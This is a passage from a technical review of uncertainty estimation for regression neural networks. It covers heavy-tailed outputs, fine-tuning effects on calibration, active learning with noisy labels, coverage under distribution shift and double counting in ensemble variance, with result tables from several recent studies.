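| Gaussian outputs | 95% | 6.36 |
| Student's t outputs | 95% | 5.20 |

If x is spread evenly, the narrowest symmetric intervals with 90% coverage at every x would average about 4.9 wide, and those from a Gaussian with exactly the right variance would average 5.7. The t outputs therefore came close to the ideal. A network trained to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles directly had narrower intervals than either and covered 90%. In 20 runs at each of three network sizes, however, its coverage sometimes fell below the target, while the t outputs' median coverage stayed above it.

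On real data, the gap between the two distributions was much larger, and outliers are probably not the main reason. On a dataset of 10,000 students with scores from 10 to 100, the Gaussian intervals were 199 wide on average for a network with one layer of 16 units, and 9 wide for one with three layers of 32. Even a network that always predicted the average score would need Gaussian 90% intervals at most about 148 wide, so the smaller Gaussian networks had trained badly. The t outputs gave widths between 6.7 and 11.0 at all nine network sizes, with coverage of 90% to 96%. This is good evidence that t outputs are easier to train under these settings, but weak evidence about heavy tails.

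They also sometimes fell short of the intended coverage. On 768 buildings with known energy loads, their median coverage was 88% to 90%, with intervals 6 to 8 wide. The Gaussian intervals covered more but were 16 to 49 wide. When predicting concrete strength, no method consistently reached 90%.

Opinions differ on whether t outputs should be the default. Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Likelihood distributions*, found that a t distribution with ν = 5 gave better predictions than a Gaussian whatever the true noise was. Their networks had no variance output, and the spread came from repeatedly sampling the weights, so the result may not carry over to mean-variance networks. *Mask2Cause* (2026) used mean and σ outputs in a model that infers which variables influence which. With heavy-tailed noise, the t loss raised the model's score from 0.64 to 0.91, but with Gaussian noise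 the Gaussian loss was better. The paper suggests switching to the t loss when the data have high kurtosis, meaning that extreme values are common.

Heavier tails help with hidden sources too, because a Student's t distribution results when Gaussian noise has a variance that changes at random from label to label. The intervals can then have roughly the right coverage at every confidence level, but the scale is still the same for all inputs, so the ranking is no better.

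### Exact labels that are hard to fit

When the labels come from a deterministic calculation, σ can reflect only the network's errors. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati studied such a case in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*. They predicted the energies of molecules, which chemists can calculate with a fast approximate method or a much slower accurate one. The two sets of labels differ in quality, but neither contains random noise.

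They compared two ways of training. In the first, they trained networks from scratch on 5,000 accurate labels for 300 passes through the data. In the second, they trained networks on 50,000 less accurate labels for 300 passes, then fine-tuned them on the same 5,000 accurate labels for 100 passes with a learning rate ten times smaller. Both methods used an ensemble of ten mean-variance networks. The ensemble's total variance combines the networks' average predicted variance with their disagreement. For each network, they kept the version with the lowest NLL on validation data. They repeated everything on five splits of the data.

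There were two kinds of shifted test. In one, 40% of the molecules were absent from training. In the other, training used the lower-energy half of each molecule's atomic arrangements, and the test used arrangements from the top 45% by energy. Each shifted test had a matching test on new examples of the kind seen in training. The AUSE and the rank correlation measured ranking. A version of the ENCE that compares variances instead of standard deviations in 15 bins measured calibration. This version can exceed 1 only if σ is too small in some bins.

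The table gives the results for the total variance, averaged over the five splits.

| Test set | Rank correlation, from scratch | Rank correlation, pretrained | Calibration error, from scratch | Calibration error, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrangements of familiar molecules | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Unseen molecules | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| New arrangements, lower energies | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
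| Higher energies | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 2.97 |

Pretraining improved the ranking on all four tests, and the AUSE improved too. It also made the predictions more accurate. On the lower energies, for example, the RMSE fell from 15.6 to 7.9 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom.

Calibration was almost unchanged on unseen molecules but much worse at higher energies. The calibration error there was about four times as large as at lower energies for training from scratch, and seven times as large after pretraining. If σ were too small by the same factor in every bin, typical errors would be about 1.6 and 2.0 times σ, respectively. Yet for both kinds of training, σ ranked the errors better at higher energies than at lower ones. The errors at higher energies are larger and easier to rank, which fits the earlier finding that the rank correlation rises when difficulty varies more.

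Before computing any score, the researchers excluded 13 to 16 of the 5,000 high-energy arrangements in each split because their atoms were closer together than any in the training data. Any one of these could have dominated the averages. The results therefore don't cover the most extreme inputs.

Recalibrating with an isotonic correction fitted on the validation set lowered the calibration error on new low-energy arrangements to 0.20 for training from scratch and 0.15 after pretraining. On the higher energies, it raised the error from 1.64 to 6.42 and from 2.97 to 8.11, respectively. The correction is flat beyond the largest variance in the validation set, so it reduced all larger variances to the same value, where the errors were largest. It barely changed the ranking.

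Most of the loss of calibration occurred during fine-tuning on the accurate labels. The predicted variances stayed reasonable on the training data but fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of the squared errors on new data. After 100 passes of fine-tuning, the variance outputs' calibration error was about 80 on unseen molecules and 200 on higher energies, so σ was roughly 9 and 14 times too small. After 300 passes of training from scratch, these calibration errors were 14 and 70. Disagreement between the networks made up for part of the shortfall in the total predicted uncertainty.

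The table shows much milder damage because it reports each model at its lowest validation NLL, which came after only one to three passes of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for a fixed number of passes would give a far more overconfident σ. Stopping early lost little accuracy here, since the error on new data barely changed while the training error kept falling.

Tolloso and colleagues think the predicted variances shrank along with the errors on the training data, which is the collapse described earlier. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the loss or resetting the variance output before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also can't explain everything, because networks trained only on the less accurate labels were overconfident at higher energies too. The pretrained networks also had more information, including less accurate energies for every molecule in the accurate set, so the better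 ranking may come from the extra data and not from the order of training.

### Noisy or hard: choosing what to label

The learned variance includes the network's own squared error as well as the noise, so σ = 3 can mean either that labels scatter by 3 around a correct prediction or that noise-free labels lie 3 away from a wrong one. *Position* (2025), a paper on estimating model uncertainty, therefore calls the learned variance a biased estimate of the noise.

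The difference hardly matters to someone withholding predictions, since both kinds of prediction are unreliable. But someone who chooses the inputs with the largest σ to label next can spend the budget on examples with noisy labels.

In *CAAL*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) met this problem when predicting properties of airborne particles from routine data such as pollution levels and weather. These properties take a lot of resources to measure or simulate. The routine data don't include how chemicals are distributed among individual particles, so similar inputs can have very different targets. The researchers trained ensembles on a few labelled examples and added more over 20 rounds, using several rules to choose them. The table gives the best R² (the share of variation in the target that the predictions explain) for three targets.

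| Rule for choosing new examples | Chemical mixing, simulated | Optical mixing, simulated | Particle coating, measured in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise variance | 0.704 | 0.703 | 0.715 |
| Smallest predicted noise variance | 0.618 | 0.679 | 0.701 |
| Largest disagreement in the ensemble | 0.737 | 0.713 | 0.719 |
| Random | 0.731 | 0.692 | 0.723 |
| All examples labelled | 0.697 | 0.712 | 0.710 |

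Choosing the inputs with the largest predicted noise was worse than choosing at random on two targets and slightly better on the third. Choosing those with the smallest predicted noise was the worst rule on all three, probably because the network already predicts those inputs well. Choosing by disagreement did better than choosing by predicted noise on all three targets, but by only 0.004 on the measured data.

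Their own rule multiplies the disagreement by one minus the predicted noise, after scaling both to run from 0 to 1. It favours inputs on which the networks disagree and the labels seem reliable. It reached 0.762 on chemical mixing and 0.734 on the Beijing data, the best result on each. These margins are uncertain because random choice also beat training on all the examples on two targets. This suggests that taking each rule's best result over many rounds inflates the scores through chance fluctuations.

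This kind of selection can still help when labels are noisy. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) tested simple binary classifiers on three small public datasets, adding labels for the examples closest to the decision boundary. With up to 30% of labels flipped, this beat random choice on average, even when errors were more common among hard examples. On one dataset, making errors more common among hard examples reduced the advantage more than flipping labels at random. The classifiers did not predict σ, and no label had more than a 45% chance of being flipped, so every label still carried some information. In regression, the noise at some inputs can be large enough to make a label almost worthless.

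This danger disappears when the labels are exact. Tolloso and colleagues let their ensembles choose 500 high-energy arrangements from a pool of 2,500 and continued training with the accurate energies. Choosing by the average predicted variance, the disagreement or their total always gave a lower RMSE on other high-energy arrangements than random choice. The gap was 2.3 to 2.5 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom for the pretrained ensembles and 0.8 to 1.6 for the others. Their starting errors were about 59 and 75, respectively. The pretrained σ was badly calibrated at these energies, but its ranking was good enough to pick useful examples.

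The size of the loss alone is a poor guide to which labels are wrong. *Beyond Small-Loss* (Li and Wang, 2026) deliberately mislabelled medical images and trained small classifiers on features from a fixed pretrained network. The distributions of training loss for correct and wrong labels overlapped by 53% to 61%. When 40% of the labels were flipped at random, 95% of the labels were correct among the 39% of examples with the smallest loss. When labels were flipped between similar diagnoses, 82% were correct among a similar share of examples, so the mistakes a tired expert would make are harder to find by loss.

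A more direct test is to label a few high-σ inputs twice, independently. If a σ of 3 comes entirely from label noise, the two labels will typically differ by about 4.2 (3√2). If they agree closely while the prediction is far off, the input is hard rather than noisy, and more labels for similar inputs are worth collecting. The second label has to come from a fresh measurement, because copying an earlier record or rerunning a deterministic calculation would reproduce the first value however noisy it was.

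## Inputs unlike the training data

The training data include both noisy and hard inputs, so σ can reflect them. In use, a network also receives kinds of input that the training data lack, such as images from another hospital or readings from an engine with a new fault. Training does not directly constrain σ for these inputs, and it may also lead the network to discard the information that distinguishes them from familiar ones.

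### What the loss does not determine

The NLL is a sum over the training points, so two networks that predict the same μ and σ at those points have the same loss, whatever they output elsewhere.

Suppose a network predicts the weight of metal parts from their volume and density. Every training part is steel with a density of 7.85 g/cm³, so the rules "weight = 7.85 × volume" and "weight = density × volume" fit the training data equally well. For a 100 cm³ aluminium part with a density of 2.70 g/cm³, the first rule gives 785 g, but the correct weight is 270 g. The training data also don't determine the predicted standard deviation, σ, at other densities. If typical errors on steel parts are 5 g, a network that predicts σ = 5 g for every part has the same training loss as one that predicts σ = 5 g for steel and σ = 500 g for any other density.

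Slavutsky and Blei (2025) describe the same problem for a classifier in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*. If an input variable hardly varies in training, its coefficient is almost impossible to separate from the constant term, so it could be large or small. An input with a new value of that variable should therefore increase uncertainty, even without its label. Their method lets each new input change the range of plausible network weights, and it simulates shifts by drawing small samples from the training data that differ from the full set.

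Without such a mechanism, σ far from the data depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Jordahn and colleagues point out that a linear variance output rises with a single weighted sum of the features, so it cannot grow in every direction away from the training data. For example, suppose the noise grows with x and a network has learned σ = exp(x/4) from inputs between −4 and 4, where σ runs from 0.37 to 2.7. At x = 12, σ is about 20, but at x = −12 it is 0.05, although the prediction may be just as wrong at both points.

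Results on toy curves can look more reassuring. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on y = x³ for x between −4 and 4, and the uncertainty bands widen outside that range. The network outputs a magnitude and a direction, and the uncertainty score measures how far the direction's length departs from 1. The paper proves that the error is at least (1 − ε) times the score, where ε is the error in the magnitude relative to the error in the direction, and argues that ε is usually small in a trained network. Beyond x = 4, however, the correct direction stays the same and only the magnitude grows, so ε could easily exceed 1. The lower bound would then be negative and give no information about the error.

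### Features that lose the difference

The variance output is usually computed from the network's internal features, which may keep only what helps the prediction, as with the faithful method. In the metal parts example, the network can drop density and colour without losing accuracy on the training data. An aluminium part then has the same features as a steel part of the same volume, so it gets the same σ.

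Representation collapse, also called feature collapse, happens when a network compresses its deeper features so much that inputs that are far apart end up with similar or identical features. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a check that compares the feature densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If an unfamiliar input has the same features as a familiar one, any density computed from those features is also the same for both. So if the two sets of densities don't overlap at all, there is no collapse between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Overlap does not prove collapse, since different features can have the same density.

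Some methods make the predicted uncertainty depend on an input's distance from the training data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. According to the paper, this is not enough by itself, because the earlier layers can still give similar features to very different inputs. *Density-Regression* (2024) makes a regressor's predicted distribution depend on the density of its features, and proves that uncertainty is greatest as this density approaches zero. The proof concerns distances between features, so it doesn't guarantee high uncertainty for an aluminium part whose features match those of a steel part in the training data.

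### Why a smooth classifier is better protected

Jordahn and colleagues argue that collapse is more dangerous for a mean-variance network than for a yes/no classifier. A classifier computes a score z(x) and converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the score is smooth, in the sense that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. At the decision boundary the score is 0 and the probability is 50%. At a distance r from the boundary the score is at most Lr in size, so the probability p satisfies

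$$1-s \;\le\; p \;\le\; s, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-Lr}}$$

With L = 1, an input within 0.5 of the boundary can't have a confidence above 62%. The limit rises to 95% at a distance of 3, so an unfamiliar input far from the boundary can still get a confident prediction.

A mean-variance network can stay confident on inputs between two groups of training data, because it outputs the standard deviation σ separately from the mean μ, and a smooth μ does not restrict σ. Suppose a network learns to count cells from images with fewer than 50 cells or more than 150. As the images change gradually from 50 cells to 150, a smooth μ passes through the values in between, but σ can stay at 3 throughout. In a smooth classifier that separates "few" from "many", the predicted probability has to pass through 50% somewhere on the way, so confidence is low around that point.

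### Coverage on eight image datasets

The counting example comes from *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023), whose benchmark remains the main reference for regression under shift. The benchmark has eight image datasets, two of them synthetic, plus two extra variants of each synthetic one. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels with one number to predict, and the training sets contain 6,592 to 20,614 images.

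The researchers compared five ways of making 90% intervals. Conformal prediction put an interval of constant width around an ordinary prediction. The ensemble used the disagreement among five ordinary networks as σ. The Gaussian method was a mean-variance network, the Gaussian ensemble combined five of these, and quantile regression predicted the ends of the interval directly. All five methods used ResNet34 networks trained for 75 passes through the data. For each method, they trained 20 networks and averaged the results over five selections from them.

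Before testing, they widened or narrowed every interval by the same amount so that coverage was exactly 90% on validation images, which came from the same source as the training images. The table gives the coverage on the test images, in percent.

| Task | Difference between training and test | Conformal | Ensemble | Gaussian | Gaussian ensemble | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell count | None | 91 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
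| Cell count, tails | Training has 50–150 cells, test has 1–200 | 55 | 50 | 54 | 59 | 52 |
| Cell count, gap | Training lacks 50–150 cells | 64 | 68 | 66 | 71 | 64 |
| Chair angle | None | 91 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| Chair angle, tails | Training has 15–75°, test has 0–90° | 62 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 66 |
| Chair angle, gap | Training lacks 30–60° | 66 | 75 | 69 | 73 | 70 |
| Wealth from satellite images | Other African countries | 87 | 87 | 84 | 87 | 82 |
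| Heart chamber volume | Training after contraction, test before it | 60 | 71 | 73 | 80 | 71 |
| Brain tumour size | Other scans from the same collection | 89 | 88 | 87 | 87 | 88 |
| Skin lesion size | Austria to Australia | 71 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 72 |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Other hospitals and staining | 84 | 81 | 59 | 55 | 68 |
| Area of buildings | US cities to rural Austria | 64 | 77 | 70 | 81 | 76 |

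All five methods came close to 90% coverage on the two datasets without shift, and none reached it on any dataset with shift. The results for 80% and 95% intervals followed a similar pattern. Conformal prediction also fell short because its guarantee assumes exchangeability, which these shifts break.

On the tails variants, the networks' intervals rarely contained the true value outside the training range. If every cell count from 1 to 200 is equally common, about half of the test images are within the training range. Coverage of 90% on those images and zero on the others would give 45% overall. The methods reached 50% to 59%, which implies that their intervals contained the true count in only about 10% to 27% of the images outside the training range. For chair angles, two thirds of the test range is within the training range, so the same calculation gives 60%, and four of the five methods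 scored 61% or 62%.

Coverage declined gradually as Gustafsson and colleagues widened the range of test targets in steps. Valdenegro-Toro reports a similar decline for classifiers, whose calibration gets worse as image corruption increases. Gustafsson and colleagues also measured the shift by the increase in average error from validation to test images. Larger increases generally went with worse coverage, although the tissue images did not fit the trend.

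On the tissue images from other hospitals, the constant-width intervals covered 84% of the true values and the Gaussian network's intervals covered 59%. The Gaussian intervals were wider on average on the validation data (1,212 pixels compared with 994), so their lower coverage came from how σ varied between images, not from a lack of overall width.

### Scores based on density and distance

Gustafsson and colleagues then let the Gaussian network decline to answer when an image looked unfamiliar. They tried three scores:

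- Feature density: they fitted a mixture of four Gaussians to the training images' features, and a low density at a new image's features marked it as unfamiliar.
- Feature distance: they took the average distance from a new image's features to the 10 nearest training images, using cosine similarity.
- The predicted variance σ² itself.

The limit for each score was set so that 95% of validation images passed. If a score distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones, far fewer than 95% of the shifted test images would pass, and coverage on those that passed would return to 90%. The table gives the coverage on the images that passed, with the share that passed in brackets, both in percent.

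| Task | No score | Density | Distance | σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell count, tails | 54 | 89 (54) | 86 (57) | 69 (69) |
| Cell count, gap | 66 | 89 (49) | 87 (54) | 65 (97) |
| Chair angle, tails | 62 | 90 (66) | 86 (70) | 65 (92) |
| Chair angle, gap | 69 | 91 (65) | 91 (67) | 69 (98) |
| Wealth | 84 | 85 (94) | 85 (93) | 85 (93) |
| Heart chamber volume | 73 | 75 (71) | 74 (91) | 75 (69) |
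| Brain tumour size | 87 | 88 (97) | 89 (95) | 88 (98) |
| Skin lesion size | 80 | 82 (85) | 81 (93) | 80 (78) |
| Area of cell nuclei | 59 | 60 (91) | 61 (85) | 59 (100) |
| Area of buildings | 70 | 77 (65) | 65 (84) | 73 (71) |

The variance output was almost useless for recognising the gaps. In the cell-count gap variant, about half of the test images had a number of cells that was absent from training, but 97% of all test images had a variance below the limit. Smoothness rules out this behaviour for a classifier near its boundary. Fewer than 1% of the tissue images from other hospitals had a variance above the limit, compared with 5% of the familiar validation images. Yet the network's intervals missed the true value 41% of the time on these tissue images.

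Feature density worked almost perfectly on the synthetic data. On the tails variant for cell counts, it rejected 46% of the images, and coverage rose from 54% on all images to 89% on those that remained. These averages imply that the intervals contained the true count for only about 14% of the rejected images, so the score identified images on which the intervals usually failed.

On the six real datasets, the density score improved coverage only slightly, and the distance score made it worse for buildings. For heart volumes, the density score rejected 29% of the images for little benefit, since the intervals covered about 68% of the rejected images and 75% of those that passed. It rejected too few of the tissue images, as 91% of them passed.

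Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain the difference between synthetic and real data. They suggest that real images may need better density models than a simple mixture. Changing the number of Gaussians or neighbours had no consistent effect, and neither did spectral normalisation, a constraint on the weights meant to preserve distances. Another possible reason is that the unfamiliar synthetic images differ from the training images in the quantity the network predicts, so features learned for the prediction also separate them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the heart images in the test set also had larger volumes than those in training.

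*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a feature-based score measures whether an input's features are atypical, but an input from a new source can have typical features. The best distance measure also depends on how the new inputs differ from the training data, which nobody knows when choosing the score.

Recent evidence from materials science is even worse. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 scores on the features of networks that predict crystal properties such as stiffness. They divided the materials by composition or crystal shape, trained on the larger group and treated the smaller one as unfamiliar. Five properties, four types of network and 15 ways of dividing the materials gave 264 usable settings.

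The best score, which uses cosine similarity to the nearest training material, separated the two groups barely better than chance, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.531 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yu and colleagues also trained classifiers on the same features with the correct group labels, which no user would have in practice. These averaged only 0.54, though they were close to 1 in a few settings. In most settings, simple classifiers could not find the difference in the features, so a better distance measure would probably not have helped. The averages exclude seven networks that had collapsed, producing identical features for every material.

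### High σ and correct σ are different goals

People often want σ to be high on inputs unlike the training data and also to match the error there. It can do both only when the network predicts those inputs badly. In the metal parts example, a blue steel part and an aluminium part are both unlike anything in training. If the network uses only the volume, it predicts the blue part as accurately as a grey one, and the correct σ is still 5 g. Its error on a 100 cm³ aluminium part is 515 g, so σ would have to be about 100 times larger to match. A score that measured only difference from the training data could flag both parts.

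If neither colour nor density varies in the training data, a network that predicts the weight of parts may drop both from its features. Dropping colour is harmless and may even help the network generalise, but dropping density is a serious fault. The training data can't be used to tell the two cases apart. An engineer who knows that weight depends on density but not on paint could identify the new parts for which the predictions shouldn't be trusted.

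Slavutsky and Blei give another example, a classifier with one input variable. If its training data lie near the decision boundary, it can still predict well on extreme inputs far from any training point. If its training data are all extreme values, it predicts badly near the boundary. In the first case, distance from the training data is a poor guide to difficulty because the distant inputs are the easy ones.

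With real data too, unfamiliar inputs are not always harder to predict. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, the average error was larger on unfamiliar materials than on familiar ones in only 153 of 264 settings. In those settings, the larger the increase in error, the better scores based on distance or density separated the two groups. Measuring the increase requires labels for the unfamiliar group, so a user can't check beforehand whether the error will be larger.

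The same scores were better at finding errors than at finding materials unlike the training data. When the researchers withheld the predictions with the most unusual features, the error on the remaining predictions fell somewhat faster than when they withheld predictions at random. The improvement was 14% to 37% of what withholding the largest errors first would have given. A score that is nearly useless for recognising a new group can therefore still help somewhat in choosing which predictions to withhold.

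*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that a classifier monitor that flags only unfamiliar inputs rejects correct predictions on those inputs and accepts wrong predictions on familiar ones. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) notes that distance scores measure shift instead of error and typically need recalibration before they can serve as error estimates. Held-out data from the training source contain few distant inputs, so they give little basis for recalibrating the scores on such inputs.

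### Telling two sets of molecules apart

Jordahn and colleagues tested only whether σ is higher on unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks on QM9 molecules and compared σ on QM9 test molecules with σ on 10,000 molecules from Alchemy, another dataset of calculated molecular properties. In this comparison, the area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen Alchemy molecule has a larger σ than a randomly chosen QM9 test molecule, with ties counting half. A constant σ gives an area of 0.5, and an area below 0.5 means that the Alchemy molecules tend to have smaller σ.

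The table shows averages over three training runs, with the best result for each property in bold. The version that predicts η₁ and η₂ uses the alternative parameterisation of μ and σ described earlier.

| Property | Ordinary NLL | η₁ and η₂ | β-NLL | Faithful | Variance fitted on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisability | 0.835 | 0.848 | **0.853** | 0.821 | 0.763 |
| Highest occupied orbital energy | 0.680 | 0.686 | 0.708 | 0.399 | **0.867** |
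| Lowest unoccupied orbital energy | 0.720 | 0.740 | 0.741 | **0.752** | 0.725 |
| Gap between these two energies | 0.698 | 0.763 | 0.679 | 0.654 | **0.893** |
| Zero-point vibrational energy | 0.760 | 0.792 | 0.809 | 0.556 | **0.812** |
| Internal energy at absolute zero | **0.914** | 0.911 | 0.895 | 0.649 | 0.709 |
| Internal energy at room temperature | 0.919 | **0.922** | **0.922** | 0.701 | 0.706 |
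| Enthalpy | **0.925** | 0.915 | 0.907 | 0.702 | 0.723 |
| Free energy | 0.821 | **0.824** | 0.819 | 0.681 | 0.706 |
| Heat capacity | 0.895 | **0.973** | 0.860 | 0.796 | 0.958 |

The areas range from 0.40 to 0.97, and every method is best or joint best on at least one property. Many of the small differences are within the variation between runs, and the lowest area, from the faithful method, has a standard error of 0.14. Even a method with a high area can raise many false alarms. With ordinary NLL training, for example, a limit on σ for the internal energy at room temperature that is low enough to catch 95% of the Alchemy molecules would also flag 37% of the QM9 molecules.

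A σ can recognise unfamiliar molecules well even if it ranks errors poorly. For the two internal energies, the enthalpy and the free energy, the nearly constant σ from ordinary NLL training had largely failed to rank the errors, but it separated the two datasets well, with areas of 0.82 to 0.93. The variance fitted on held-out data had ranked the errors better, but its areas were only 0.71 to 0.72. A σ that hardly varies can still have a high area because the area depends only on the order of the values. The area also doesn't take account of the errors on the Alchemy molecules, so it can't show whether σ had the right size there.

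Jordahn and colleagues' results also fit the idea that later layers lose information about how unlike the training data an input is. On all ten properties, a variance output fitted to the third of the network's five layers separated the datasets better than one fitted to the last layer. A single linear output on all the layers did better than their mixture of layers on eight of the ten properties and tied on another. However, the last layer may still have contained the information in a form that a linear output couldn't use, as they found for the spread on familiar molecules.

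An area below 0.5 is not always a fault. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) tested evidential networks, which predict a distribution over possible means and variances and derive model uncertainty from it. On BACE, a dataset of potential drug molecules, this uncertainty tended to be lower for molecules with new core structures than for those with familiar ones, with an area of 0.445. On a second dataset, CDK2, the area was 0.603.

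The paper's explanation is that the familiar BACE molecules include closely related compounds with very different potencies, which are hard to predict, while the new molecules form more uniform families. If the network's errors are also smaller on the new molecules, its lower uncertainty there is correct. The area cannot show whether this is the case, but comparing errors with σ in both groups would.

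### Whether σ matches the error after a shift

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested whether intervals from 12 methods still have the right size on seven engineering datasets under three degrees of shift. In the mildest case, training and test data came from a random split. In the intermediate case, the test data leaned towards one end of a physical variable such as temperature but still overlapped the training data. In the hard case, the test data for five datasets did not overlap the training data. Examples included concrete older than any in training and a power plant on hotter days. For the other two datasets, the test data came from an engine with a new fault and from an air-quality sensor in winter after training on autumn data.

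With a random split, the 95% intervals from conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval, and no method was systematically better than the others. Ensembles ranked their errors correctly, but their σ was too small. Coverage fell most where the prediction error grew most (rank correlation 0.74), so the intervals did not widen enough to match the errors. The data were tables and the shift was physical, so Gustafsson and colleagues' result was not limited to images.

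Gaussian processes reached full coverage in some cases, but only with intervals twice as wide as the target's range. Their coverage also depended on the kernel, the function that sets how quickly uncertainty grows with distance. Choosing the kernel on the training source changed coverage under hard shift by up to 47 percentage points in either direction.

This is part of a wider problem with tuning. Improvements on validation data from the training source predicted improvements with a random split and under the intermediate shift, but they were almost unrelated to improvements under the hard shift, with a rank correlation of 0.04.

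One method weights the held-out examples to resemble the new inputs, and gives an infinite interval, which amounts to giving no prediction, when too few relevant examples remain. It did this for 85% of the inputs under hard shift and 98% on the five datasets without overlap. Lawal and colleagues consider this legitimate, since the data contain no evidence about such inputs. The finite intervals had close to 95% coverage, except on the concrete dataset, where there were few of them and only 67% contained the target. The method can't detect a change in how the target depends on the input, because its weights depend only on the inputs.

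Newer methods have not removed the difficulty. *TrustMix* (2026) adapts pretrained models so that they degrade gracefully under shift. It improved the NLL under shift on all its benchmarks, most of all on photographs of faces. However, its coverage was only comparable to that of other methods on the faces, and slightly worse on weather data from stations and periods absent from training.

Lawal and colleagues recommend splitting the held-out data by the unit in which the network will be used, such as the engine or the measuring station, and reporting coverage for each subgroup. For a network used in hospitals, this means holding out whole hospitals instead of random images. The result still covers only the shifts present in the data. Gustafsson and colleagues trained their building networks on Austin and Chicago and tested them on rural Austria, Vienna, and Kitsap County in the United States.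 They thought Vienna and Kitsap County might be closer to the training data than rural Austria, but found no clear trend in coverage.

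## Adding disagreement between several models

Separately trained networks often extrapolate differently on inputs far from their training data, so a wide spread in their predictions can indicate that the data did not determine the answer. An ensemble adds this spread to the σ values of its members.

### The ensemble formula

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train M mean-variance networks, five by default, from different random starting weights and with the training examples in different orders. Every network sees all the data, because training on random resamples gave worse results. At a given input, network m predicts μ_m and σ_m. The ensemble's prediction is an equal mixture of the M Gaussians, which they approximate by one Gaussian with the same mean and variance:

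$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{average predicted variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m-\mu_*)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Suppose three networks predict 7, 10 and 13, with σ values of 1, 2 and 2. The ensemble predicts the mean, 10. The average predicted variance is (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3, and the disagreement, measured as the variance of the three predictions, is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6, so the total variance is 9 and σ is 3. People usually read the average predicted variance as noise uncertainty and the disagreement as model uncertainty.

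The sum would be right if each σ_m² contained only noise and the disagreement matched the model error of the average prediction. But training fits σ_m² to the network's whole squared error, which includes its own mistakes. Let D be the disagreement. For any true value y,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (y-\mu_m)^2 = (y-\mu_*)^2 + D$$

The networks' average squared error is therefore larger than the squared error of their average prediction by exactly D. If each σ_m² matched its own network's expected squared error, the average predicted variance would already include D, and the formula would add it again:

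$$\sigma_*^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu_*)^2\big] + 2D$$

Suppose the true value in the example is 11, with no noise, so the three networks' errors are 4, 1 and 2. If each network predicted a σ equal to its own error, the average predicted variance would be 7. Adding the disagreement of 6 would give a total variance of 13, while the squared error of the average prediction is 1. The total is too large by 12, which is twice the disagreement.

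The same identity implies that the networks' average squared error is at least D, so if their average predicted variance is below D, at least one σ_m is too small. The original σ values of 1, 2 and 2 are an example, since their average variance is 3 and D is 6.

In practice the double counting and the collapse of σ partly offset each other, as in Tolloso and colleagues' molecular networks. A scale factor fitted on held-out data can correct the remaining error if it is fitted to the ensemble's total variance rather than to each network separately. However, this factor will mostly reflect inputs where D is small, and is a poor guide to the right scale for inputs where D dominates.

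### Errors that all the networks share

Disagreement measures how far the networks are from each other, not how far they are from the truth. Suppose that, at some input, each network's prediction is the correct mean plus an error b that all the networks share, plus an independent error of its own with variance τ². Averaged over many such ensembles,

$$D = \tau^2\Big(1-\frac{1}{M}\Big), \qquad \text{squared model error of } \mu_* = b^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{M}$$

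With five networks and τ = 1, D is 0.8. If b = 0, the squared model error of the average prediction is 0.2, so D is four times too large. If b = 3, that error is 9.2, so D is more than ten times too small. Training more networks does not help, because D does not depend on b.

The metal parts from the previous section are an extreme case. If all five networks had learned to compute weight from volume alone, they would make nearly the same error on the aluminium part and hardly disagree. Networks share errors because they share training data, an architecture and a loss, and because the same information is missing from their inputs. The average predicted variance can still cover b² on familiar inputs, since it was fitted to errors that include b², but nothing in training makes either the variance or the disagreement cover it on unfamiliar inputs. This may be why ensembles improved coverage on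 most of Gustafsson and colleagues' shifted image datasets but did not restore it to 90% on any.

### A robot simulator with a good ranking and the wrong scale

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined a system that relies on disagreement alone. The Robotic World Model is a network that predicts how a four-legged robot, ANYmal D, will move. Fifty times per simulated second, it predicts 45 numbers that describe the robot, such as joint angles and body speed, using its own earlier predictions as input. A control program learns to make the robot walk inside this simulator, in runs of 100 steps, or 2 seconds.

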